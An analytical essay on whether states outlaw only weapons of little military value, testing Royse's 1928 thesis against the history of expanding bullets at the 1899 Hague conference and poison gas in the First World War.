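# Do states ban only weapons of little military value?

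## The claim and how to test it

Governments have tried for more than 150 years to outlaw particular weapons by treaty. According to Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, many lawyers count the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding projectiles, as the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a weapon. Later treaties ban poison gas, biological weapons, lasers designed to blind and anti-personnel landmines. Other agreements limit weapons without banning them, by capping the number of battleships or missiles a state may own or restricting how its forces may use a weapon. Some of these agreements have held for decades, but the rules for submarines and bombers collapsed in wartime.

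A long-standing explanation of this uneven record is that states give up a weapon only when it is of little use to them. If that is right, weapons treaties mostly record judgements that soldiers had already made, and their humanitarian language explains very little. Campaigns against weapons that armies really want would also be a waste of effort. The claim has several versions, though, and a case that disproves one may not disprove another.

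Restraint means not building, keeping or using a weapon that a state could have, whether or not a treaty requires it. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any formal agreement, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a historical review of attempts to control weapons.

### Royse's argument

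M. W. Royse gave the fullest early statement of the claim in *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), where he considered whether law could protect cities from bombers. He argued that a legislature can restrain people who pursue their own advantage because the state has authority over all of them. In war the opposing interests belong to sovereign states, and no "super-sovereign" has the power to limit either side. Royse concluded that a conference on the rules of war can tidy up practices that armies already accept, but fails when it tries to restrict a weapon that some state considers vital.

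He then looked for exceptions in the conferences from Paris in 1856 to Washington in 1921–22, and found that states lost no military advantage by giving up the weapons the conferences abolished. He called the soft-nosed bullet ineffective. Poison endangered the army that used it, and was condemned by custom long before any treaty banned it. The 1899 prohibition on dropping projectiles from balloons dated from when the only aircraft was the free balloon, which drifts with the wind and was nearly worthless for bombing. Conferences had also produced the Red Cross rules on the treatment of the wounded, but those helped every army and put no state at a disadvantage.

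Royse's best evidence is the First Hague Conference of 1899, because conditions there were so favourable to limiting arms. The Tsar had called it to halt the arms race, and public enthusiasm was strong enough to embarrass the delegates. They still rejected a five-year freeze on military forces and budgets, a similar proposal for navies, and restrictions on rifles, naval guns, gunpowder and explosives. Royse's analysis of the votes shows that most of the small states favoured a five-year freeze on small-arms design, while the great powers opposed it, except Russia, which had helped to propose it. No state wanted a restriction on gunpowder. The conference closed with a wish that governments would examine the possibility of limiting their armed forces.

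Royse wrote in his foreword that at no time in modern history had an effective weapon been "voluntarily curbed to the disadvantage of the Power possessing the weapon". This thesis is narrower than the popular version, that states ban only useless weapons. If two rivals both own an effective weapon, and each fears the other's more than it prizes its own, they can give it up together without either being worse off. That would disprove the popular version but not Royse's. Disarmament that a victor forces on a beaten enemy is no counterexample to Royse's thesis either, because it isn't voluntary.

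A government that signs a treaty freely presumably expects to gain by signing. If "disadvantage" means any net loss as the signatory sees it, no treaty could contradict Royse, and he has told us nothing about weapons. His claim has content only if "disadvantage" means something an outsider could check, such as a weaker position against the most likely enemy.

Royse did not stick to the careful wording. Later in the book he writes that the Hague conferences had restricted no effective weapon, without mentioning who would have lost by it. On the next page he writes that a weapon will be restricted "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness", which is a claim about degree and allows for exceptions. He also did not believe that usefulness explains everything, and left room for what he called social sanction, meaning the minimum standards of a civilisation. No Western army of his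 day skinned its prisoners alive, and he thought that poisoned projectiles would stay unlawful even where a commander could plead military necessity.

### Three versions of the claim

Realism is the view in international relations that states, with no authority above them, put their own security and power first. Royse was writing about law, but he shares the premise that states have no super-sovereign above them. At least three conclusions about weapons can follow from this premise, and his book contains traces of all three.

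In its strong form, the claim is that states never effectively ban a weapon of real military value. Scharre and Lamberth call this oversimplified. They accept that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, and that states put their own security first. But they also find cases where governments accepted restrictions on effective weapons, because war is horrible and leaders sometimes try to make it less so.

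The tendency version, which is weaker and easier to defend, is that the more valuable a weapon is, the harder it is to ban, other things being equal. Most of the modern literature on weapons law supports something close to this. Watts, a law professor and reserve army lawyer, compared the history of about a dozen kinds of weapon and identified six properties that seem to affect whether states will accept regulation: the weapon's effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military hospitals can treat the wounds it makes, how far it upsets the existing military and social order, and how notorious it is with the public. He writes that effectiveness "may be" the most important, and he distinguishes two kinds. Some weapons give access to enemies whom other weapons cannot reach, as flame weapons do against soldiers inside fortifications. Despite intense campaigns against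 flame weapons, states have agreed only to restrict their use near concentrations of civilians. Other weapons give dominance, up to the power to win a war outright. Watts's example is the atomic bomb, and he expects any new weapon of comparable power to be as hard to regulate.

Crootof (2015) discusses outright bans in *The Killer Robots Are Here* and argues that states will not willingly give up "uniquely effective weaponry". The word "uniquely" is important. A shorter piece from the same year, *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, combines her list of factors with Watts's into twelve features that favour a ban. The first is ineffectiveness, and the second is the existence of other means to a similar military end. The list also includes, lower down, a clear and narrow scope, violations that others can identify, and earlier regulation of similar weapons.

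Scharre and Lamberth divide much the same material into two questions: whether states want to control a weapon, and whether they can. The first depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible it seems to them. The second depends on a clear line between what is allowed and what isn't, on states' ability to comply in practice and to check on each other, and on how many of them have to agree. Scharre and Lamberth rank military value as the most important influence on the first question. Their leading comparison, between nuclear and chemical weapons, supports this ranking. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering and more civilian deaths, so if horror were the deciding factor, states would have abolished them first, but they banned chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones.

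The agreement among these authors counts for less than it might, because Scharre and Lamberth built their scheme on the other two and all of them work from much the same cases. None of them measures value on a scale, so "other things being equal" is a matter of judgement. Watts acknowledges that political, cultural and religious factors may matter more than anything about the weapon itself. He also points out that states may accept limits on a weapon's use even if they won't ban it. If he is right, a weapon's value may influence the kind of restraint states accept as much as whether they accept any.

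The great-power version of the claim is that states ban a weapon once the strongest among them no longer need it, and that the strong then press the ban on the weak. The historian Bret Devereaux's account of why modern armies gave up gas is one example. An older one, in Royse, is privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack enemy merchant vessels. Britain and France, which had large navies, condemned it as barbarous at the Paris conference of 1856. The United States had a small navy and refused to sign. President Pierce explained that abolishing privateering would make the great naval powers better able to attack and leave other states with less to defend themselves. His government offered to accept the ban only if all private property at sea became immune from capture. The United States came to accept the ban as its navy grew, which Secretary of State Lansing conceded in 1916.

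The case of privateering fits the great-power version, but many others don't. Watts finds that dominant states have often tried to outlaw weapons that threatened their position, and that few if any of these efforts worked. Medieval churchmen failed to suppress the crossbow, which he thinks they condemned to protect the mounted nobility. Britain failed to get the submarine banned, more than a century after Earl St Vincent described it as a weapon "which they who commanded the seas did not want". A strong state's lack of need for a weapon is evidently not enough to produce a ban. But it might still be necessary for one, and the great-power version is worth testing in that form.

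### What counts as value

All three versions depend on the word "value", and people who argue about them often mean different things by it.

A weapon's absolute value is its effect on the battlefield, considered on its own. Royse had this in mind when he described military men judging the torpedo and the aerial bomb on range, mobility and destructiveness. Absolute value is the easiest kind to observe and probably the least useful for predicting what states will give up. A state may lose little by giving up a deadly weapon if something else does nearly the same job.

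The better measure is therefore value over replacement, which is what a weapon achieves beyond what the best available alternative would achieve at the same cost. For the United States of 1856, armed merchant ships had a high value over replacement, since the alternative was a large navy that the country did not have. Sixty years later it had one, and privateers added very little. Crootof makes the same distinction between "effective" and "uniquely effective" weapons, noting that lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily can often serve the same purpose as lasers that blind him permanently. Weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays are an even clearer case. Ordinary metal fragments disable a soldier just as well, so states lost almost nothing by outlawing undetectable ones, and the ban helped military surgeons.

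Neither of these measures accounts for the enemy's use of a weapon. One-sided value is what a state gains if it alone uses the weapon. Mutual value is what a state gains or loses if both sides use it, compared with neither using it. The two can have opposite signs, and for many weapons they probably do. Generals and diplomats may disagree about a weapon only because generals who ask for it tend to think of its one-sided value, while diplomats who propose a treaty usually think of its mutual value.

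A weapon's mutual value can also differ between the two sides. A weapon that threatens expensive fleets has negative mutual value for the state with the largest fleet, but may have positive mutual value for its poorer neighbour. At the 1899 conference, the smaller naval powers defended the submarine torpedo boat for roughly this reason.

Finally, states act on a weapon's perceived military value, which may be far from the value it proves to have in later wars. A test of the claim should therefore use the estimate that officers and governments held when they made their choice, however wrong it was. Scharre and Lamberth point out that with new technology, some governments will want to restrict a weapon early because they fear an arms race, while others will refuse because they do not yet know what they would be giving up.

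### The danger of circularity

Low military value can explain a ban only if there is evidence for it other than the ban itself. If we infer that a banned weapon was never worth much because armies manage without it, the strong version of the claim becomes true by definition, since every apparent exception would be counted as another useless weapon.

Watts writes that chemical weapons never seemed to offer enough military advantage to count as effective, and he thinks the ban on them partly reflects this. Scharre and Lamberth conclude the reverse. Even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which narrow his view, make breathing difficult and spoil his aim, so they think many more states would use it if military value were the only consideration. Both readings fit the ban, so choosing between them requires evidence of gas's military value that does not depend on what states later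 signed. The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald have raised this difficulty as an objection to realist explanations.

Evidence of military value exists for many weapons. Armies leave records of what they bought, trained with and planned to use before any negotiation began. Officers write assessments that they do not expect foreigners to read. States outside a treaty can still use the weapon, and their choices show how much they value it when no rule binds them. The best evidence comes from cases in which a weapon's usefulness changed while the proposed rule stayed much the same, because one can then see whether its usefulness or states' support for the rule changed first.

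Bombing from the air comes close to this. In 1899 the powers unanimously accepted a five-year prohibition on dropping projectiles from balloons. Royse observes that nobody expected balloon bombing to have a practical military use within those five years and that the declaration still allowed experiments, so the states gave up nothing they could have used. By the second conference, in 1907, steerable airships were flying. The large continental powers refused to give up the new weapon for even five years, and of the great powers only Britain and the United States ratified the renewed declaration. After the First World War had shown what bombing could do, a commission of jurists drafted detailed restrictions in 1923, but no state ratified them.

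Jessup gave the same account more briefly in *International Law and Totalitarian War*, a Second World War editorial. He wrote that military men were content to see a ban on a weapon that "then seemed unimportant", but agreement became impossible once its importance was plain. He dated the easy agreement to 1907, which is too late according to Royse's evidence. He had also worked through the manuscript of Royse's book, so his account is not independent evidence. Still, the weapon's perceived value clearly rose before willingness to accept a rule fell. The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany had also sharpened by 1907, however, so the rise in perceived value may not be the only explanation. Royse adds that the explosive bullet followed the same pattern. It was prohibited in 1868 but accepted in the 1923 draft, after airmen had found a use for it.

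Evidence from after a ban needs more caution. When armies stop training with a weapon, improving it and planning around it, the weapon becomes less useful to them, so an assessment made thirty years later will show a low value that the ban helped to cause. Public statements are also unreliable. Watts remarks that campaigners have learned to publish detailed studies of how little a weapon achieves, because states give up ineffective weapons more easily. Officers who want to keep a weapon have an incentive to present it as effective.

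A single case would refute the strong version of the claim if a leading army rated the weapon above the substitutes available at the time, a government gave it up while still facing serious rivals, and the restraint lasted under strain. Some violations are compatible with lasting restraint. Scharre and Lamberth note that even the most successful agreements have had violators, and they count an agreement as successful if it restrains what states build or do. Requiring perfect compliance before calling a weapon "effectively" banned would make the claim circular again.

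One case cannot refute the tendency version, which already allows for exceptions. Evidence against it would be that, across many weapons whose value had been estimated from earlier records, the highly valued ones proved no harder to ban than the others. The available cases are a skewed sample for this test, because diplomats rarely spend years on a treaty that they expect every general staff to reject. The weapons that are hardest to ban therefore hardly appear among the attempts, and the record probably understates how much value matters. Weapons that nobody wants are also missing, because nobody bothers to ban them.

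If the great-power version is right, the strongest states should lose interest in a weapon before it is banned and then lead the effort to spread the ban. A ban that a leading power accepted while it still relied on the weapon would count against this version. So would a ban that small states pushed through over the great powers' objections, if it changed what those powers did. If the great powers stayed outside the ban and carried on as before, that would support the version instead.

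Refuting Royse's own careful sentence requires another kind of counterexample, a state that freely accepted a ban and ended up measurably weaker against its rivals. A mutual sacrifice that left both sides better off would refute the strong version but not Royse's sentence.

### A worked example

A simple numerical example shows how states can refrain from using a weapon even when it is valuable. Two equally strong states, A and B, both own the weapon and meet in a series of conflicts. In each conflict, each state decides whether to use it without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

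| | B refrains | B uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| A uses it | 4, −6 | −3, −3 |

The weapon's one-sided value is 4 and its mutual value is −3. In a single conflict, each side does better by using the weapon, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 0 if the other side refrains, and −3 instead of −6 if the other side uses it. Both therefore use it and get −3, although each would prefer the 0 from mutual restraint.

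Now let the conflicts repeat, and suppose that the first use ends restraint for good: from the next conflict onwards both sides use the weapon every time. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state puts on the next conflict compared with the present one. It is low when leaders are impatient, or when they doubt that there will be a next conflict. A state that keeps to restraint gets 0 throughout. A state that breaks it gets 4 now and −3 each time afterwards, which adds up to

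4 − 3(*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …) = 4 − 3*w*/(1 − *w*).

A state gains nothing overall by breaking restraint when this sum is zero or less, which happens when *w* is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. So a state that cares about the next conflict a little more than half as much as the present one will refrain from using a weapon that would bring it a clear gain today.

If the lone user's gain is 0.5 instead of 4, perhaps because a permitted weapon achieves nearly as much, the required weight falls to 1/7, which even quite short-sighted governments can meet. This illustrates the tendency version of the claim, in which restraint gets harder as a weapon's value over replacement rises but never becomes impossible.

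In general the threshold is *g*/(*g* + *c*), where *g* is the lone user's gain and *c* is what each side loses when both use the weapon. Doubling every number in the table leaves the threshold at 4/7, so a weapon that is twice as important in every respect is no harder to give up. A larger mutual loss makes restraint easier. If each side lost 12 instead of 3 when both used the weapon, and being the only victim meant an even larger loss, a weight of 1/4 would be enough. A more destructive weapon can therefore be easier to renounce, as long as the extra harm falls on both sides. In this example, the tendency version holds for one-sided value but not for destructiveness as such.

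The example assumes that each side notices a breach at once. If the victim instead needs one more conflict to work out what happened, the cheat collects his 4 twice, and the required weight rises to about 0.76. This is one reason Scharre and Lamberth give so much attention to whether states can observe each other. Even a high enough weight does not guarantee restraint. If each side expects the other to use the weapon from the start, both will use it, and patience alone won't change that. The states also need a shared expectation of restraint, which is easier to form around a simple rule such as "no gas" than around one with many exceptions.

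The restraint in this example depends entirely on retaliation in kind, which means answering the use of a weapon with the same weapon. Royse thought the deterrent effect of reprisals doubtful at best, and feared that they gave savagery a legal excuse. Scharre and Lamberth, by contrast, argue that fear of the enemy's reply, not foreign disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war. If Royse is right, something else must explain any case in which an army left a useful weapon unused. One possible explanation is a taboo, a shared belief that using the weapon is unacceptable however useful it is.

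Retaliation in kind can also fail because the two sides are unequal. One state might come out ahead even when both use the weapon, with a payoff of 1 instead of −3. It would gain 4 by breaking restraint and keep gaining afterwards, so the threat of retaliation in kind would not deter it. Its opponent would have to threaten something else or offer something in exchange. The United States, for example, asked for the immunity of private property at sea in exchange for giving up its privateers.

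Restraint fails completely when first use wins the war, because the victim cannot reply and there is no next conflict to weigh. The comparison is then between 4 and 0, whatever the value of *w*. Watts reaches a similar result from history, naming war-winning weapons as the most resistant of all. He adds that the war-winning power of nuclear weapons has been debatable for some time, now that several states own them. In the example, if the victim can still strike back, the attacker again has something to lose by using the weapon, however destructive it is.

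## Expanding bullets

The Hague conference of 1899 banned expanding bullets, which Britain was making in several factories and its War Office considered indispensable. Royse nevertheless called them "non-effective" in *Aerial Bombardment*. In the Washington Examiner's *The Arms Control Minefield*, Stuart Koehl later claimed that conventions have only ever banned weapons that were obsolete or more trouble than they were worth, and he gave the soft lead bullet as an example of an obsolete one.

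### How the bullet works

Rifle bullets of the 1890s had a lead core inside a thin envelope of nickel or nickel steel, which kept the lead in shape as it passed down the barrel. If the envelope covers the whole nose, the bullet usually keeps its shape in the body too. It travels point first for some distance before it turns sideways, and may exit having done comparatively little damage.

An expanding bullet is designed to deform when it hits its target, according to Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies. Manufacturers leave the tip of the lead bare, hollow it out or cut slits in the envelope around the lead. The lead then spreads, and the wider bullet slows down faster, so it gives up more of its energy early in the wound and is less likely to pass through and strike someone else. Cuthbert Wallace described such wounds in 1901. The entry hole looked ordinary, but a finger pushed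 inside met a much larger cavity with the ends of broken bone sticking into it.

The British army wanted this effect because it had recently lost it by replacing the .45-inch Martini-Henry rifle with the .303-inch Lee-Metford, which fired a lighter and faster jacketed bullet. After the Chitral campaign of 1895, on the north-west frontier of India, veterans complained that the new bullet did not stop determined attackers. Crossman, a writer on firearms, joked twenty years later that hitting the hillmen with it "seemed merely to exasperate them". The ammunition works at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making open-tipped bullets, and the Woolwich factory in England produced its own expanding designs. British troops fired expanding bullets on the Indian frontier and in Sudan in 1898.

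### The debate at The Hague

A similar proposal had failed at a conference on the laws of war in Brussels in 1874, when the Swedish delegation asked for a ban on soft lead bullets because they tended to expand in flesh. The Prussian delegate objected that most continental armies used them and that changing would cost too much. By 1899 those armies had switched, for other reasons, to small-calibre rifles with jacketed bullets. Few armies apart from the British still wanted a bullet that expanded, so the other governments would lose almost nothing from a ban. This supports the tendency version of the claim, because support for the ban came after governments had less to lose from it. However, newspaper reports of the wounds in Sudan had also roused the public by then, so what governments stood to lose was not the only thing that had changed.

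Swiss and Dutch delegates raised the subject of expanding bullets, which the Tsar's programme for the conference had not mentioned. Major General Sir John Ardagh, Britain's director of military intelligence, had to defend them. He argued that a "civilised" soldier hit by a small bullet lies down and waits for the stretcher, but a "fanatical barbarian" with the same wound "continues to dash on, spear or sword in hand", and may cut off your head. Arthur Raffalovich of the Russian delegation replied that such distinctions offended the humanitarian spirit of the age, but many Europeans made them. Even Friedrich von Esmarch, a German surgeon who had appealed to the conference for a ban, conceded that the bullets were perhaps excusable against enemies who gave no quarter.

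The Dutch had a better answer to Ardagh, because they fought colonial wars too. General den Beer Poortugael told the conference that small-calibre bullets were enough to stop an attack. In private, a Dutch delegate said that his country's colonial army was happy with fully jacketed bullets, which went through stockades and jungle to reach the men behind them.

Much of the argument was about an experiment by Paul von Bruns, a professor at Tübingen, who had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and published a description of the damage. The Russian Colonel Gilinsky relied on it. Ardagh objected that Bruns had not used the dum-dum, and the surgeon Alexander Ogston supported Ardagh, identifying the Tübingen bullet as a soft-nosed Mauser made in Germany. Ardagh did not mention that some of the expanding bullets from Britain's home arsenals behaved much like the German one. Greenwood, in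 *The Law of Weaponry at the Start of the New Millennium*, remarks that states have seldom compared the injuries from different weapons scientifically before condemning one of them. Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, argued at the time that the conference was condemning the dum-dum without proof that it was needlessly cruel.

Crozier proposed forbidding any bullet that causes excessive injury, rather than bullets built in a particular way, because a manufacturer could get round a technical description by doing the same damage in another way. Other delegates answered that states would quarrel over what "excessive" meant, which would make a general rule easier to break. The Spectator, a London weekly, called Crozier's amendment "very sensible" but reported that the conference had rejected it. On 22 June, only Britain and the United States voted against the ban itself. Five days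 later, according to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, John Dillon asked ministers whether Ardagh had spoken with the government's authority.

In the final text, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907), the parties agree not to use "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those whose hard envelope has cuts in it or does not cover the whole core. The declaration does not restrict making or storing the bullets. It applies only in a war between parties, and lapses as soon as a non-party joins either side. It therefore would not have protected Britain's colonial enemies even if Britain had signed.

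### What the British thought of the bullet

In a memorandum written before the conference, Ardagh anticipated Royse's argument by almost thirty years. He thought the 1868 ban on exploding bullets had lasted because armies had never made the bullets part of their tactics, and that states could agree to restrict a new weapon only if it made no difference to the outcome of a war. Britain depended on technology to make up for its small army, so he opposed nearly every restriction on the agenda. By his own reasoning, Britain could easily have given up a useless bullet.

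The usual explanation for Ardagh's vote, colonial warfare, is doubtful because the declaration would have let Britain go on using the bullets in India and Africa. He wrote that he would have been content with the restriction, except for some doubt whether the existing English bullet met the requirements "for even civilized warfare". He apparently wanted to be able to use expanding bullets against Europeans, perhaps to break up cavalry or bayonet charges. He may also have feared that a treaty would discredit the bullets in the colonies, whatever its terms. The army had already paid to develop the bullet, manufactured it at home and issued it for campaigns on two continents, which is further evidence of its value.

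So "non-effective" wrongly describes the bullet's perceived military value in 1899. Koehl's "obsolete" doesn't fit either, because the dum-dum was only a few years old, though the heavy lead bullet was on its way out by then. He dates the ban to 1896 and writes that most armies changed to fast, jacketed bullets shortly after it, but they had already changed. The British opened the jacket to recover the old lead bullet's effect.

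Britain stopped using expanding bullets before any treaty required it to. When the Boer War began in October 1899, neither Britain nor the Boer republics were parties to the declaration, so it did not legally bind Britain. The government nevertheless switched its troops back to the ordinary Lee-Metford bullet, and the *Daily Mail* praised the decision. Almost no British newspaper defended the dum-dum during the war, although several had done so before it. The government may also have feared that the Boers would reply in kind, since they had modern rifles and could have obtained soft-nosed bullets.

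According to the UK Treaty Series, Britain joined the declaration on 30 August 1907, one day after Portugal, which had signed the declaration on gas shells in 1899 but not this one. By then the army had dropped its plans for expanding bullets, and a new Liberal government wanted a reputation for supporting arms control. Its military delegates still advised it to sign only if every other state did. They feared meeting an enemy whose bullets had "high stopping efficiency" when British soldiers had nothing similar, which suggests they thought expanding bullets had military value.

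### What armies gave up

Rifle-armed armies gave up little in practice by forgoing expanding bullets. Infantry in a European war had to hit the enemy at long distances and through cover, not just stop men at close range, and a bullet that spreads on impact penetrates less. Hamilton and Barker, two British defenders of the dum-dum, argued that this made it more humane, because it would injure only one man, while a fully jacketed bullet might pass through two or three and badly wound a fourth. A general could prefer the jacketed bullet for the same reason.

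Higher speed also made up for much of the wounding power that bullets lost when they were jacketed. Koehl writes in the Washington Examiner that muzzle velocities rose from around 1,000 feet per second with black powder to nearly 2,700 with the newer propellants. Energy increases with the square of speed, so a bullet half as heavy as its predecessor but 2.7 times as fast carries about 3.6 times the energy. Koehl adds that bare lead tended to melt in the barrel at these speeds, which gave armies a non-humanitarian reason to use full jackets.

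A fast jacketed bullet can also cause terrible wounds without expanding, because it may turn over in the body or break into pieces. W. F. Stevenson, who had written about the wounds from expanding bullets, pointed out in 1914 that Germany's new pointed bullet, which people were calling humane, tumbled at the slightest resistance. Ogston had argued in 1899 that weight and velocity caused most of the damage, and that it hardly mattered whether one modern bullet broke up a little more than another.

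Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, concluded that obeying the declaration's strict wording does not always prevent very large wounds. They knew of allegations but no proven violations, and thought the treaty could be called effective by that measure. The two findings are probably connected, because states can easily obey a rule about how a bullet is built if a permitted bullet has much of the same effect.

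Crozier had foreseen this problem, and American designers have since made ammunition that comes close to the limit he objected to. In 2010 the US Special Operations Command and the Marine Corps adopted the Mk 318, a rifle round that has to remain effective after passing through car windows and doors. Government lawyers approved the round, and the Small Arms Defense Journal, a trade publication, treats their approval as further clarifying what the 1899 declaration allows.

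### Police forces and pistols

Expanding bullets offer a much greater advantage over fully jacketed ones in police pistols than in army rifles. Many police forces issue hollow-point pistol ammunition, whose bullets have a cavity in the nose. A typical 9 mm pistol bullet carries roughly 500 joules of energy, less than a third that of a modern 5.56 mm rifle bullet, and is too slow to wound reliably by tumbling or fragmenting. A fully jacketed pistol bullet may also go straight through a suspect and hit a bystander. Expansion helps with both problems, and the loss of range and penetration matters little to an officer firing across a room.

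The US Army came to a similar conclusion about its own pistols. When it chose the M17 as its new service pistol in 2017, it adopted both a jacketed round and a hollow-point round, the M1153, for situations where a bullet that passed through its target might endanger people behind. Some American special forces have also complained that the standard M855 rifle bullet was not effective at the short ranges of urban fighting. Ardagh had made much the same complaint about the .303.

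The United States never joined the declaration, so its choices suggest what an army does without a treaty obligation. It has generally issued full-metal-jacket rifle ammunition anyway, and turned to hollow points for a weapon in which jacketed bullets perform worst. This is what we would expect if the choice depends on how much better a weapon is than its alternative. The US is an imperfect test, though, because American troops fight alongside allies that have accepted the ban, and US lawyers review new ammunition whether or not a treaty requires it.

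### The legal dispute

In its *Law of War Manual*, the US Department of Defense maintains that expanding bullets are unlawful only if they are "calculated to cause superfluous injury". This is close to Crozier's position, and the manual cites his objections. The department reviewed the question with the State Department in 2013 and decided that the 1899 prohibition was not part of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. It also argues that armies have avoided expanding bullets partly for practical reasons, such as the risk of malfunction, so their disuse does not prove that states consider them inhumane. This turns Royse's claim about military value into a legal argument, because disuse for practical reasons is poor evidence of a legal duty.

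The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes the opposite view. It treats the ban as customary law in civil wars as well as wars between states, and Australia, Britain and Canada condemn the bullets in their military manuals. Both sides accept the wider rule against unnecessary suffering. The ICRC's *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* reports that many states interpret this rule as a balance between injury and military need, and that some also consider whether other means were available. Considering the alternatives means estimating a weapon's value over replacement. Some of the link between bans and low value is therefore built into the law, since a cruel weapon is more likely to be judged lawful if it has no good substitute.

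The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, made it a war crime to use expanding bullets in a war between states. Its members agreed in 2010 to extend the crime to civil wars, though the amendment applies only to states that accept it. The United States reads the crime as covering only bullets that are also calculated to cause superfluous injury, so an American soldier may carry a hollow-point pistol round that would be unlawful under the British manual. The declaration is still in force, and the Dutch Treaty Database, kept by the government that holds the original, lists both Russia and Ukraine as parties.

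### Value over replacement

British officers in 1899 believed that a bullet that stopped a man at close range gave a real advantage to the side using it, and police forces and the US Army believe the same today. For an army with modern rifles fighting a similar army, however, expanding bullets offered little improvement over jacketed ones. They were only slightly more effective at short range, and less effective at long range or through cover.

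The strong version of the claim holds if "real military value" means an advantage over the available alternatives, but not if it means only that the weapon works. Even under the first definition, Britain's accession comes close to refuting the claim, because the army's delegates were still uneasy in 1907, although the army no longer planned to use the bullets by then. Royse's careful sentence is easier to defend than his label. Britain, the one power that had adopted the bullet, refused the ban while it still wanted the weapon and later accepted the ban with no obvious disadvantage.

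Small states and rival great powers pressed this ban on Britain, then the largest empire in the world, and it did not cover the people least able to defend themselves. The great-power version is therefore wrong about the direction of pressure. It is partly right about the timing, since the ban became general among the European powers only after Britain had lost interest.

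## Poison gas in the two World Wars

The delegates who banned expanding bullets in 1899 also banned gas shells, which no army yet possessed. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, as published by the ICRC, the parties promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Like the bullet ban, the promise applied only in a war between parties and lapsed if a non-party joined. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the gas ban largely because they thought it insignificant.

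The United States rejected the ban on poison gas at both Hague conferences. Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, quotes an American delegate who had noticed "a certain disposition" to "attach odium" to his country's position. The UK Treaty Series records that Britain accepted both the gas ban and the rule on bullets in 1907. This is consistent with the claim that states tend to ban only weapons of little military value, since governments were giving up a weapon they did not have. In 1915, sixteen years after the first conference, keeping the promise began to mean giving up a weapon they could use.

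### Gas from 1915 to 1918

France used tear gas in August 1914, according to the University of Kansas Medical Center's *Gas in the Great War*. German troops made the first large attack with a lethal gas on 22 April 1915, opening 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along six kilometres of front near Ypres in Belgium. The wind carried the cloud into French and Algerian trenches. Chlorine inflames the lungs until they fill with fluid and the victim drowns. *Proliferation of Chemical Warfare* (Weekly, 1988) describes how two divisions collapsed, leaving a gap four miles wide.

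Weekly, a US Army colonel, calls this a clear violation of the 1899 declaration. That is less certain, because the declaration covered projectiles and this gas was released from cylinders. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly covered. On a strict reading, it ceased to apply in 1917, when the United States, which was not a party to it, entered the war. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery.

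The German chief of staff, Falkenhayn, had seen the Ypres attack mainly as a diversion and had no reserves ready to push through the gap. British factories made 2.5 million protective hoods in June 1915, so the Germans could not count on the same surprise again. When Britain first used gas, at Loos that September, the air was almost still and much of the gas stayed around the British trenches. In three days it injured more than 2,600 British soldiers and killed seven.

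From then on, chemists on each side worked to defeat the other's masks. In December 1915 Germany introduced phosgene, which is much more poisonous than chlorine. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* explains that phosgene victims often seem stable at first, but their lungs fail later. 1914-1918-Online's *Gas Warfare* reports that British troops already had an improved hood for that attack, and that by January 1917 all of them had a mask connected to a charcoal filter. In July 1917 Germany began firing mustard gas, an oily liquid that blisters the skin through clothing and stays in the soil, so a mask was no longer enough. Britain had about 20,000 gas casualties in the 27 months before mustard gas was introduced and more than 160,000 in the 16 months after, according to *Weekly*.

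By the end of the First World War, artillery delivered most gas. Gas shells made up about half of German artillery ammunition, 35% of French and 25% of British. They were usually used to wear the enemy down. Gunners who had to keep their masks on for hours grew tired and fired more slowly, and gas disabled the horses that brought up their ammunition. Mustard gas could also close a stretch of ground to attacking infantry.

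The belligerents in the First World War used about 125,000 tons of chemical agents, which killed about 90,000 people, according to *Trauma-toxicology*. Spartacus Educational's *Poison Gases in the First World War* breaks similar totals down by country.

| | Gas casualties | Deaths | Deaths per 100 casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 475,340 | 56,000 | 12 |
| Germany | 200,000 | 9,000 | 4.5 |
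| France | 190,000 | 8,000 | 4 |
| British Empire | 188,706 | 8,109 | 4 |
| United States | 72,807 | 1,462 | 2 |
| All countries | 1,296,853 | 91,198 | 7 |

Casualty figures for gas in the First World War are rough, and historians dispute the Russian ones in particular. Gas caused less than 1% of all deaths in the war, and more than nine in ten of its recorded casualties survived. Russia, which was slow to supply good masks and took over a year to use gas itself, suffered about 60% of the gas deaths. Gas was evidently far more dangerous to an army without protection.

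### Did gas fail?

Sir James Edmonds, the British official historian, wrote in 1947 that gas "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose". L. F. Haber, an economic historian whose father Fritz had led Germany's gas research, also called it a failure, arguing that it was too unpredictable and that respirators had blunted its effects. If they are right, the strong version of the claim easily explains the later bans, because governments were outlawing a weapon that had failed.

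Albert Palazzo's *Seeking Victory on the Western Front* (2000) disputes this for the British army, arguing that gas was highly effective at suppressing German firepower and wearing down morale as one part of a combined attack. The Wilson Quarterly's review of the book, published under the same title, adds that the British methodically built gas into their doctrine and training. Sheffield, in *Albert Palazzo, Seeking victory on the Western Front*, finds the argument persuasive but possibly a little overstated. He notes that the British made gas their main weapon only once, at Loos, and that production problems limited its effect in the offensives of 1916 and 1917.

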